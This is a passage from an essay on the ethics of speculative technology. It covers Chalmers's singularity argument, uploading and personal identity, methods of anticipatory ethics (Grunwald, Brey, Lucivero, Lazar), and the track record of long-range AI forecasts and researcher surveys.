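| Extending the method gives AI+ | Conceptual, from the meaning of "extendible" | Nothing |
| More intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems | Empirical | AI systems that improve at most tasks but add less and less to AI research |
| Enough such steps reach AI++ | Mathematical, if each step multiplies intelligence by at least δ | Nothing |

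### The commentaries and Chalmers's answer

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his rough count, fifteen endorsed the singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were firmly sceptical. He had hoped that sceptics would say which premise they rejected, but only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. He called the method partly successful.

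Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that existing AI was a long way from human level. Chalmers replied that this may cast doubt on forecasts of human-level AI within years, or perhaps decades, but does little to undermine a forecast of centuries. He is right, but nobody now alive is likely to see a deadline centuries away.

According to Chalmers, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's (2012) main point about uploading is that neurons keep adapting, so a simulation would have to include the chemistry that lets them adapt. He answered that this makes simulation a bigger task but not an impossible one. In reply to a similar worry from the cultural studies scholar Arkady Plotnitsky, he expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure, and one more after that for the body and its surroundings.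 He conceded that "these seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". Writing out the premises shows where such an estimate enters the argument but does not make the estimate any better.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who are sympathetic to the singularity, raised a more awkward problem. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had evolved. Our own evolution is therefore weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are better evidence. Chalmers thought the evolutionary argument was still worth taking seriously, but he relied mainly on emulation.

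This weakens the connection between premises 1 and 2, because he had said that emulation might not be extendible. His argument now depends on emulated brains helping researchers find a better method, which is plausible but is a further claim about the world.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to premise 3 that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every increase to meet a fixed minimum. The reply is logically correct, but we still don't know whether real machines would keep improving by at least that much. Chalmers thought his case might depend largely on this question, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

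Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests several flaws in this argument. We may not know how to train the first superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Because the two arguments have the same form, a defender of the singularity who replies that machines differ from pupils in these respects needs evidence about machines.

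Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, stressed how much the qualifications weaken the conclusion. He reads the timetable as saying that AI++ will not arrive within the lifetime of anyone alive today, although "within centuries" strictly includes next year. He also reads the argument as making the likelihood of AI++ depend on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers was content with the limited conclusion, and he considered the most likely defeater to be a lack of will to build such machines or a decision to prevent them. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still expect no superintelligence. A forecast also requires a probability that people will go ahead, which the premises do not provide.

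### One upload, two uses

In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, Maslen (2015) distinguishes hypotheticals that clarify a concept from those that support a recommendation. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine" that changes people's intentions whenever they are about to do something very harmful. They used it to examine what freedom of action is and why it is valuable, not to propose building such a machine.

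Debates about enhancement drugs are often less clear about whether the drug is imagined or real. Ethicists imagine a perfectly safe pill that cures fatigue and ask whether surgeons should have to take it. Maslen thinks the answer can teach us about professional duties, but it doesn't settle what a medical college should say about modafinil, a real drug that keeps people awake. Modafinil has side effects, works differently in different people and affects how much they need to sleep later. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom similarly separates scenarios meant as symbols or entertainment from those that people should judge by their literal plausibility. He says sound decisions require realistic pictures of the future.

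Uploading can serve either purpose. Suppose a dying woman lets a clinic scan her brain, a process that destroys it, and run the resulting program in a robot. The robot has her memories and behaves as she did. Has she survived?

To answer this, we can stipulate that the scan is perfect and vary the case. If the clinic runs the program in two robots, they cannot both be her, since they are two individuals and she was one. Yet each is related to her exactly as the single robot was. So either having her memories and character is not enough to be her, or whether she survives in one robot depends on whether the clinic also runs the program in another.

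Now suppose a surgeon replaces her neurons one at a time, as in Moravec's story, and she stays conscious throughout. The philosopher Barry Dainton holds that she would survive this procedure, because her stream of consciousness continues, but would not survive the destructive scan. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that she would survive either, partly because they think a person cannot get from one place to another without passing through the space between. Chalmers replies that Yale remained the same university when it moved to New Haven, possibly by mere decree. He thinks gradual uploading would preserve a person at least as well as destructive uploading, but he also has some sympathy for the view that there are no deep facts about survival.

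None of this depends on how likely uploading is, since the two robots would be just as puzzling if someone proved that the scanner could never be built. Wittgenstein objected to exotic examples for a different reason. He thought that our concepts depend on certain facts about the world, and that we may be unable to apply those concepts once we imagine the facts to be different. People developed the idea of "the same person" when nobody could be copied. If he is right, the puzzle may have no answer, but that would be equally true if uploading already existed.

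Suppose instead that the woman is healthy and wonders whether to pay a company to preserve her brain after death, in case someone can upload it later. She can no longer stipulate that the scan is perfect. She has to estimate the chances that preservation keeps the detail that matters, that somebody develops the scanner, and that the company lasts long enough to use it. If she puts these at 10%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the ones before, the program has a 0.2% chance of ever running. If she also gives even odds that the program would be her, her chance of surviving is 0.1%. A government deciding whether to allow the sale would need similar estimates, and would also want to know what the company tells its customers.

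The question about identity is only one factor in this calculation, but a negative answer would settle the matter. If destructive scanning is death, nobody has reason to buy it as a way to survive, however good the scanners become. Likewise, if hospitals would be wrong to force surgeons to take a perfectly safe pill, they would be wrong to force them to take modafinil. Maslen is therefore a little too strict in saying that idealised examples can yield only theoretical knowledge. If the ideal version of a technology is unacceptable, the real one probably is too, although idealised examples cannot show that a real technology is worth having.

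An argument for acting on a possibility should state how probable it is. Bostrom does this in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He claims that there is a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within fifty years, that this would have immense ramifications, and that the scenario therefore deserves serious attention. A critic can dispute the first claim directly.

Chalmers makes a similar argument in reply to commentators who thought other topics more important. He says that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. It is hard to object to so small a demand. But the 1% is an extra assumption, because his argument from AI to AI++ allows centuries for the transition and assumes there are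 no defeaters.

### Ethics in the dark

In *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark*, Bostrom (2007) considers what ethicists can contribute when nobody can put sensible probabilities on what a technology will do. He says that the long-term effects of a technological revolution are unpredictable and that the part human choices play in bringing one about is problematic. A revolution may also change culture and perhaps human nature, and presumably the standards by which people will judge it.

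Inventors, funders, regulators and voters still have to decide what to do. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short version of the case, Bostrom complains that moral philosophers have written a lot about war, abortion and the environment but hardly anything about technological revolutions, although arguably nothing else people do has such wide effects. He proposes learning from earlier revolutions such as agriculture, printing, nuclear physics and the internet. We can ask how the methods people now recommend for assessing nanotechnology would have worked in equivalent circumstances in the past.

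Someone who assessed Gutenberg's press in the 1450s could have foreseen cheaper Bibles. The press also helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and Bostrom notes that improved presses later mass-produced *Mein Kampf*. No contemporary could have weighed those effects against one another. Agriculture would have been just as hard to judge. The population grew rapidly, nutrition got worse at first, and the denser population eventually sped up technological development.

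Bostrom thinks the exercise might make people more modest about long-term prediction. It might also make them notice effects they tend to overlook, such as changes in the balance of power or in what people want, and pay closer attention to the further technologies a revolution makes possible. Finally, it might lead them to think about the institutions that gather information and make decisions. This last suggestion is the most useful for people who cannot predict a technology's effects, because an institution that can detect trouble early and respond to it is worth having whatever the trouble turns out to be.

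Bostrom thinks a rule against personal attacks can be worth having in a debate, even though it excludes some real evidence. He points out that a scientist's funding and career incentives are often relevant to whether we should believe a claim, and critics who ask who profits from talk of superintelligence would agree. But he thinks debates that allow unrestricted personal attacks tend to degenerate into feuds.

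A weakness of Bostrom's historical sample is that it includes only revolutions that happened. Someone who hears that nanotechnology will be revolutionary cannot yet know whether it belongs with them or with the promised revolutions that never came. Bostrom does say "if we believe" that nanotechnology will amount to a revolution, but the comparison doesn't help us decide whether to believe it.

Modesty about prediction also counts against some speculative ethics. If nobody in the 1450s could have judged the effects of printing, we should be wary of anyone who claims to know how enhanced people will live in 2150. Nordmann similarly denies that anyone can anticipate a world in which people have different values. He concludes that ethicists should return to present issues, while Bostrom would have them help build institutions for changes that nobody can yet describe.

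## Rules for limiting speculation to what can be known now

Several philosophers of technology defend a compromise between returning to present issues and preparing for changes that nobody can describe. They agree with Nordmann that much speculation is careless, but think people can learn something useful about a technology before it exists. They have proposed rules for deciding which claims about the future are good enough to support advice.

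### Grunwald's explorative philosophy

Armin Grunwald has run the German parliament's technology assessment office since 2002. Technology assessors advise decision-makers on the likely consequences of technologies. In the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), he says that assessors need scientific models to project from the present because they have no data from the future. On his view, every picture of the future consists of things people know, assume or want now.

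In a 2010 reply to Nordmann and Rip, Grunwald concedes that ethicists need criteria for telling mere speculation from more plausible futures. He also thinks that reflection on speculative technologies can never count as applied ethics, so nobody should present it as advice on design or regulation, but he does not conclude that it should stop. According to *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011), he thinks Nordmann and Rip confuse applied ethics with "explorative" philosophy, and he finds their demand for "reality checks" misleading. An explorative philosopher who studies mind-reading machines asks what people mean when they talk about them, how much knowledge supports what they say, and what they assume about human beings.

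This gives Nordmann much of what he wanted, since he had already exempted thought experiments that nobody presents as foresight. The main difference is that Grunwald also wants someone to analyze the forecasts critically.

Grunwald grades the parts of a forecast by how well they are supported, with established present knowledge as the firmest kind. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* quotes his description of two weaker kinds, the assumption that certain things will carry on as usual and ad hoc assumptions that people simply "set" without grounding in knowledge. Moravec's forecast of human-level machines contains all three. It uses his figures for the retina, assumes that hardware would keep improving at the same rate, and relies on little more than hope that fast hardware would lead to a mind. The grades don't give a probability, because an ungrounded assumption may still be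 true, but they show which part of a forecast to argue about.

According to Grunwald, how people can use a set of forecasts depends on how much the forecasts differ. If they converge, a government can look for the best policy. If they differ moderately, it can look for a "robust" policy, one that works tolerably well in all of them. His example is a set of scenarios for the world's energy demand in 2050, which differed by factors of two to four. If the forecasts differ so much that no policy is robust, people can still study them to learn about the present. In *What Does the Debate on (Post)human Futures Tell Us?*, Grunwald (2016) asks what the debates about enhanced humans and their successors reveal about the present.

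Vision assessment, which he helped to develop, is one way to answer it. Assessors identify the values and ideas of a good life that a vision contains, and find out whether the people it would affect share them. For example, a company that promises to defeat death by uploading assumes that a person survives if her memories and character do. A customer who thinks her body is part of who she is might reject the product even if it worked perfectly.

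Böhle (2015), in *Desorientierung der TA oder Orientierungsgewinn?*, objects to this "hermeneutic turn" from studying consequences to interpreting visions. According to Böhle, a colleague at Grunwald's institute, Grunwald reasons that without robust knowledge of the consequences, assessors can only interpret the stories and debates. Böhle describes the starting point differently and wants assessors to study practices and processes even for very new technologies. This seems the better choice when researchers are already building something, but otherwise there may be little to study except the stories.

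### Brey's three levels

Philip Brey is more willing to forecast. Anticipatory ethics means identifying the moral problems of an emerging technology early enough to shape the technology, and Brey's *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012) divides this work into three levels.

At the technology level, ethicists study a set of techniques and the problems that nearly any product of them would share. Engineers can tell them most of what they need to know. Developers of nuclear energy, for example, knew early on that any reactor would produce radioactive waste. Ethicists also ask at this level whether a technology might lead to something dangerous, as people asked about nuclear technology and the bomb. At the artefact level, they study what engineers make with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. At the application level, they study particular uses, so a robot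 that cleans houses and the same robot assisting a disabled person are separate cases.

The artefact and application levels require forecasts. Brey would start with existing forecasting studies and then consult engineers, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. He would even take ideas from science fiction, as long as someone checked whether they were feasible.

Staying at the technology level would be safer, but Brey points out that the most general problems are not always the most important. Nuclear weapons, for example, matter more than any general feature of nuclear technology. An ethicist who stayed at the technology level could have warned that someone might build a bomb, but could not have considered what particular weapons would do or who might use them.

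Once ethicists have a description of a device, they check it against a list of values. Brey wants them to define each value by conditions they can look for. For example, if they define privacy as the right to control access to information about oneself, they can ask whether people would control access to their results from a brain scanner. He admits that any list is incomplete. Most lists, for instance, have no entry that would lead someone to ask whether robots have rights.

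His method is only as reliable as the forecasts it uses, and he doesn't say how unreliable they must be before ethicists should stop using them. Forecasting is hardest for what Brey (2017) calls enabling technologies. Penicillin is a stand-alone technology with a specific use, whereas steam engines were combined with many other inventions to make products in many industries. AI is more like the steam engine, so forecasters have far more artefacts to predict.

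### Plausibility checks and techno-moral scenarios

Lucivero and colleagues test the promises themselves. They notice that a typical promise contains three claims: that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that the result will be good. Nordmann and Rip's reality checks deal mainly with the first claim.

The main example is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. Each sperm cell that passes between two electrodes briefly changes the electrical resistance, and the device counts the changes. It was promoted as offering more privacy, more reliable diagnosis and lower costs.

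To check feasibility, Lucivero and colleagues recommend visiting the laboratory, where scientists have less reason to impress people than in a press release. The chip's developers did not think it accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests, or to give a result from a single measurement. This affects usability, since a man might have to repeat the test many times and still visit the clinic. Patients, doctors and insurers can say whether they would accept this. As for desirability, a doctor may want control over the results, while a patient may claim the freedom not to see the doctor at all.

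Claims about feasibility tend to be too bold, but Lucivero and colleagues find that claims about desirability tend to be too timid, because the people making them assume that values will stay the same. Technology can change what people value. For example, the contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation, and Lucivero and colleagues argue that this removed one of the main grounds for condemning homosexuality.

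A claim is "plausible" in their sense if it makes sense to a particular audience. They answer the objection that audiences find many false claims plausible by arguing that comparing audiences exposes the assumptions of each, since engineers know about chips and doctors know about clinics. This works well for a fertility test, and Lucivero's later book, *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies*, applies this kind of appraisal to two more biomedical technologies. It works less well for superintelligence, because AI experts disagree about whether superintelligence is feasible, and comparing their assumptions does not show whose are right.

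Techno-moral scenarios are meant to anticipate changes in values as well as in technology. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding proposed a three-step method for writing them, which Brey summarises. First, the scenario writers describe the new technology and the current moral beliefs and rules that apply to it. Then they use the patterns of past controversies to work out what people will probably argue about. Finally, they judge which outcome of the argument is most plausible and describe the resulting rules. The three researchers' own scenario follows medical experiments on human beings in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030.

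Brey objects that this approach predicts which controversies will arise, while ethicists should want to know which ones ought to arise. The public may overlook a serious problem inside a complicated device, or quarrel over a misunderstanding. A scenario with three controversies in a row also has about a 22% chance of being right if its writers have a 60% chance of predicting each outcome correctly. Nordmann thinks that anticipating a world with different values is incoherent. That seems too strong for a twenty-year scenario about medical research, but such a scenario is more useful as a reminder that values change than as a guide to how they will change.

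### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar made these ideas specific to AI in an April 2025 essay on anticipatory AI ethics. He thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be small.
- The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

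Lazar thinks the first condition is clearly met. He recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought fluent language and common sense would require general intelligence, and that soon afterwards language models produced almost anything a talented person could. He had seen two reasons why such models might stop improving. They spent the same amount of computation on every word, however hard the problem, and they chose each word based on the previous ones, so they tended to continue a bad line of reasoning. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps and can revise them. Lazar infers that these two obstacles have shrunk, but he does not infer that progress will be unlimited.

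He admits that the second condition is contentious, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption. His reply is that every sector of society depends on computer systems owned or controlled by companies that conduct or finance frontier AI research, and that an update can reach billions of users. The search method behind Google took about five years to get from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a method for predicting clicks could get from a conference to Facebook's 700 million users in months. (These are examples of software reaching users. They don't show that hospitals or courts would change as fast.)

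On the third condition, Lazar mentions a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth and a permanent advantage for cyberattackers over defenders. On the fourth, he thinks AI gives ethicists an unusual opportunity because the developers of an AI agent must decide how it should behave. Ethicists can advise on whether to permit human cloning, but they can hardly alter how it works.

The technological horizon is Lazar's term for the range of futures that can be understood from present technology and institutions. If we imagine an AI system unrelated to any that exists, we have few constraints on what it can do and nothing to adjust today. If we also imagine a different society, we have to invent a whole world before we can say how the system would affect it.

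Inside the horizon, Lazar recommends looking for particular hazards and opportunities instead of predicting how everything will turn out. Agents based on language models, for example, carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. They may stall for years because they work in demonstrations but not reliably, they may match a competent computer user, or they may surpass people entirely. Without choosing among these outcomes, Lazar observes that a few large platform companies dominate the economy these agents will enter, and infers that the agents could concentrate power further. Other things may outweigh this tendency, but someone could act on it now, for instance by building agents that answer to their users.

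Nordmann's examples show that readers and journalists drop the "if" from conditional projections like this, even when the original author was careful to include it. Lazar's claim that such projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype is therefore too optimistic.

Lazar's example of success is also less helpful than it looks. Researchers warned that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits them with keeping the harm smaller than one might have feared. He may be right, though nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. But his cases, including a racist photo classifier and facial recognition that was less accurate for some groups, are systems that people had already built, so Nordmann could approve of all this work without changing his position.

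### Three ways to reason about transformative AI

Lazar uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society, with unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He compares predicting its effects to predicting what someone will do with infinite wishes from a genie. He still thinks ethicists can approach it in three ways, ranging from cautious to ambitious.

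The cautious approach is to examine a future that somebody else says they want. Some companies, for example, say they are trying to build safe superintelligence. Lazar asks how the public would control it, because a machine could be safe and obedient and still take decisions away from voters. He argues that a company without an answer is putting democracy at risk, and people can criticize it for that today.

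A less cautious approach is to ask which assumptions of existing institutions and theories would fail. Political philosophers generally take for granted that people are roughly equal in ability and are vulnerable to and dependent on one another. A software agent that counted as a moral person could divide into several agents or merge with another, which would disrupt any rule that relies on counting persons. Lazar wants a list of what will need replacing, and doesn't try to say what the new rules should be.

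The ambitious approach is to construct a moral or political theory for the transformed world. Lazar wants philosophers who take this approach to explain step by step how AI could get society from its present structure to the new one. He thinks this is easier to justify than simply imagining a society ten years after the change. The approach is still the riskiest of the three, because transformative AI affects everything and nobody can hold the rest of the world fixed while studying one part of it.

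### An AI agent and an emulated person

Suppose legislators want advice on who should be liable when an AI agent spends its user's money badly, and on whether a program made by scanning a dead woman's brain should inherit her house.

| Rule | The agent | The emulated woman |
|---|---|---|
| Grunwald's grades | Knowledge of working systems, plus the assumption that markets carry on much as now | Mostly ad hoc assumptions about scanners, models and courts |
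| Brey's technology level | It acts without supervision, whoever builds it | Someone can copy, pause or alter it, whoever builds it |
| Brey's other two levels | Experts can describe likely products and users | Experts would have to invent them |
| Lucivero and colleagues' checks | Developers, shoppers and shops can all be consulted | Scientists can discuss feasibility, but there are no users to ask |
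| Techno-moral scenario | People may come to expect less care from a buyer who uses an agent | People may stop regarding death as a single event |
| Lazar's horizon | Inside | Outside, unless emulation is much closer than it appears |

All the rules allow advice on the agent, and none supports a detailed inheritance law for emulated people. In the second case, they all leave open the smaller question of where existing law assumes that nobody can be copied. If two copies of the woman exist, they cannot each own the whole house, and it is unclear how many votes they have. Grunwald would call this explorative philosophy, Brey would put it at the technology level, and Lazar would add it to his list of assumptions that may fail. AI agents that counted as persons would raise the same problem without emulation.

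### Where the horizon lies

The rules agree this easily partly because the two cases are so far apart. Superintelligence lies somewhere between them, and here Lazar's rule depends on his beliefs that transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to present ones and that the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He sees a non-trivial chance of transformative AI within a decade, and thinks it would probably come from the companies building AI now and resemble existing systems at least as much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model of 2025, resembles GPT-2, a language model of 2019.

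R1 and GPT-2 have similar architectures, but someone who understood GPT-2 thoroughly in 2019 would still have struggled to predict what R1 could do. Lazar himself says many people were wrong about language models as late as 2022. We may be able to infer from similar architectures where developers can intervene, but not what they will need to prevent.

The two answers also depend on how fast AI develops. If it takes sixty years, both the systems and the world will probably be very different. If an intelligence explosion happens next year, the world will look familiar when it starts, but after a few rounds the systems may have been designed by other AI systems. Answering yes to both with confidence means forecasting progress so fast and direct that neither society nor the machines will have changed much. Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that forecast, and it is the kind of forecast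 the horizon was supposed to limit.

Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and another gives it 2%. Both think that, if it does, the systems will resemble today's with probability 0.7 and, given that, the world will resemble today's with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives within ten years and inside the horizon is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%, for the first person and about 1% for the second. Because they differ on how likely early arrival is, they disagree about whether the work is worth doing, even though they agree about the horizon for early arrivals.

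Lazar says that if the answers are no, anticipatory ethics for transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent. The conclusion about urgency does not follow, because an unfamiliar danger is harder to study but not necessarily further away. If an unfamiliar kind of system could transform society in three years, preparing for it would be very difficult and also very urgent.

His cautious method largely avoids this problem. When a company announces that it is building superintelligence, people can examine that promise now, whether or not the company can keep it. Nordmann also wanted ethicists to examine what researchers promise. Listing the assumptions that may fail requires only a rough idea of what the machines could do, whereas a full theory of society after transformative AI depends on a correct forecast.

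## How good long-range technology forecasts have been

Whether superintelligence lies inside Lazar's horizon depends partly on when it might arrive, so it matters how well anyone can forecast its arrival. Nordmann and Rip complained that hardly any institution holds people to account for claims about future technology. Forecasters address this complaint by stating what will happen, by what date and with what probability, and then scoring their predictions against what happened.

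Much of the method comes from a tournament in forecasting world events that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began in 2011. IARPA set 100 to 150 questions a year, including whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013 (quoted in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, 2014). According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), a team of online volunteers recruited by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won easily and even beat the intelligence agencies' analysts. Tetlock and Mellers called the top 2% of their volunteers "superforecasters".

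### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so that about 30% of the events she rates at 30% occur. She can achieve this without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also needs resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't.

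The Brier score rewards both. For N yes-or-no questions, let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Another well-calibrated forecaster, who says 10% on half the mornings and 50% on the other half, scores 0.17 because she can tell the drier days from the wetter ones.

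Forecasters also do best under this rule by being honest. Someone who believes the probability is p but announces q adds (q − p)² to her expected score. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts in IARPA's tournament had an error of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for ordinary participants'.

### The mathematics olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, applied these methods to technology and catastrophe. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute published a first check of their accuracy, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

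One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. As the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If we treat it as a yes-or-no question, the scores are:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
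- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI system had reached the standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

One such surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times. But the participants also underestimated AI on three other tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

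| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| The QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average Brier score* | *0.82* | *0.58* |

(I.e. treating all four as yes-or-no questions. The scores are calculated from the probabilities.)

The four outcomes were not independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four results. The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four happening was about 3 in 100,000 if they were independent, and 2.3% if they were as closely linked as possible. So the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

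Judging forecasters only on events that happened is also unfair, because low probabilities always look bad there. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

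The participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules are hard to beat on such questions.

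### Hits and misses in older predictions

Few older forecasts included probabilities, so graders can usually only count how many came true, and even that is hard. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little he could learn from. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, and few included confidence levels. He concluded that we don't know much about whether people can forecast well over such periods.

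In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In one of the better tests of long-range forecasting, Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges counted fewer than half of them as good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, though an unusually steady trend in hardware made computing easier to predict.

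Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Müller and Bostrom, citing a later paper from the same project, warn that such predictions cluster around 25 years ahead "no matter at what point in time one asks". Émile Torres has used the record of expert polls to argue against panic, according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*.

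The clustering suggests that many people choose a date near enough to be interesting but too far away to embarrass them if they are wrong. We can't tell from it whether the recent dates are wrong, since a forecast of "in twenty years" made in 2012 could still come true by 2032.

Kurzweil's accuracy rate depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from a book he published in 1999, and counted 86% as correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade 172 of his predictions for the same year, and they rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. Volunteers gave that rating to about a quarter of his predictions for 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu, who used a stricter standard on a different selection, gave him 7%. Much of the gap comes from vague wording. If Kurzweil predicts that people will "commonly" use a device,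 a generous grader may accept a few million users, while a strict one may require a majority.

Karnofsky (2022) defended long-range forecasting in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He had commissioned Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov was right on roughly half the predictions the graders could judge, while Heinlein did much worse. Karnofsky thought this respectable given how difficult the questions were. Luu objected that a hit rate means little without knowing how easy the predictions were. He is right, and stated probabilities would fix this problem. A person who is right half the time has done well if she gave each prediction a 50% chance, but badly if she called them all certain.

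### Surveys of AI researchers

In the oldest survey that Müller and Bostrom describe, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Müller and Bostrom report that 18% wrongly expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, but the largest group, 25%, chose more than fifty years. The popular claim that AI researchers always expect success within a generation is therefore untrue of many of them.

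The results of later polls depended a great deal on who took part. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said it would take more than fifty years before machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on general AI gave machines a 50% chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people invited from the conferences on general AI replied, but only 10% of those from a Greek AI association did.

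AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences by what year there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. This standard is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results.

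| Survey year | Researchers | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The last survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10% of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

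Every revision moved the date closer. That is a bad sign for the earlier forecasts, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Three revisions by different samples don't prove a persistent bias, but together with the results of the 2022 tournament they make such a bias fairly likely.

A worse problem is that the answer depends on the question's wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so this date should be no later than the date for tasks. The 2024 respondents put it at 2098, which is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) adds that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each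 person's answers and then combine the curves.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection effects as a further weakness, since people optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Even if she is right about the sampling, that would not remove a 56-year contradiction. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers now expect faster progress than they did in 2016, but they offer little support for any particular year.

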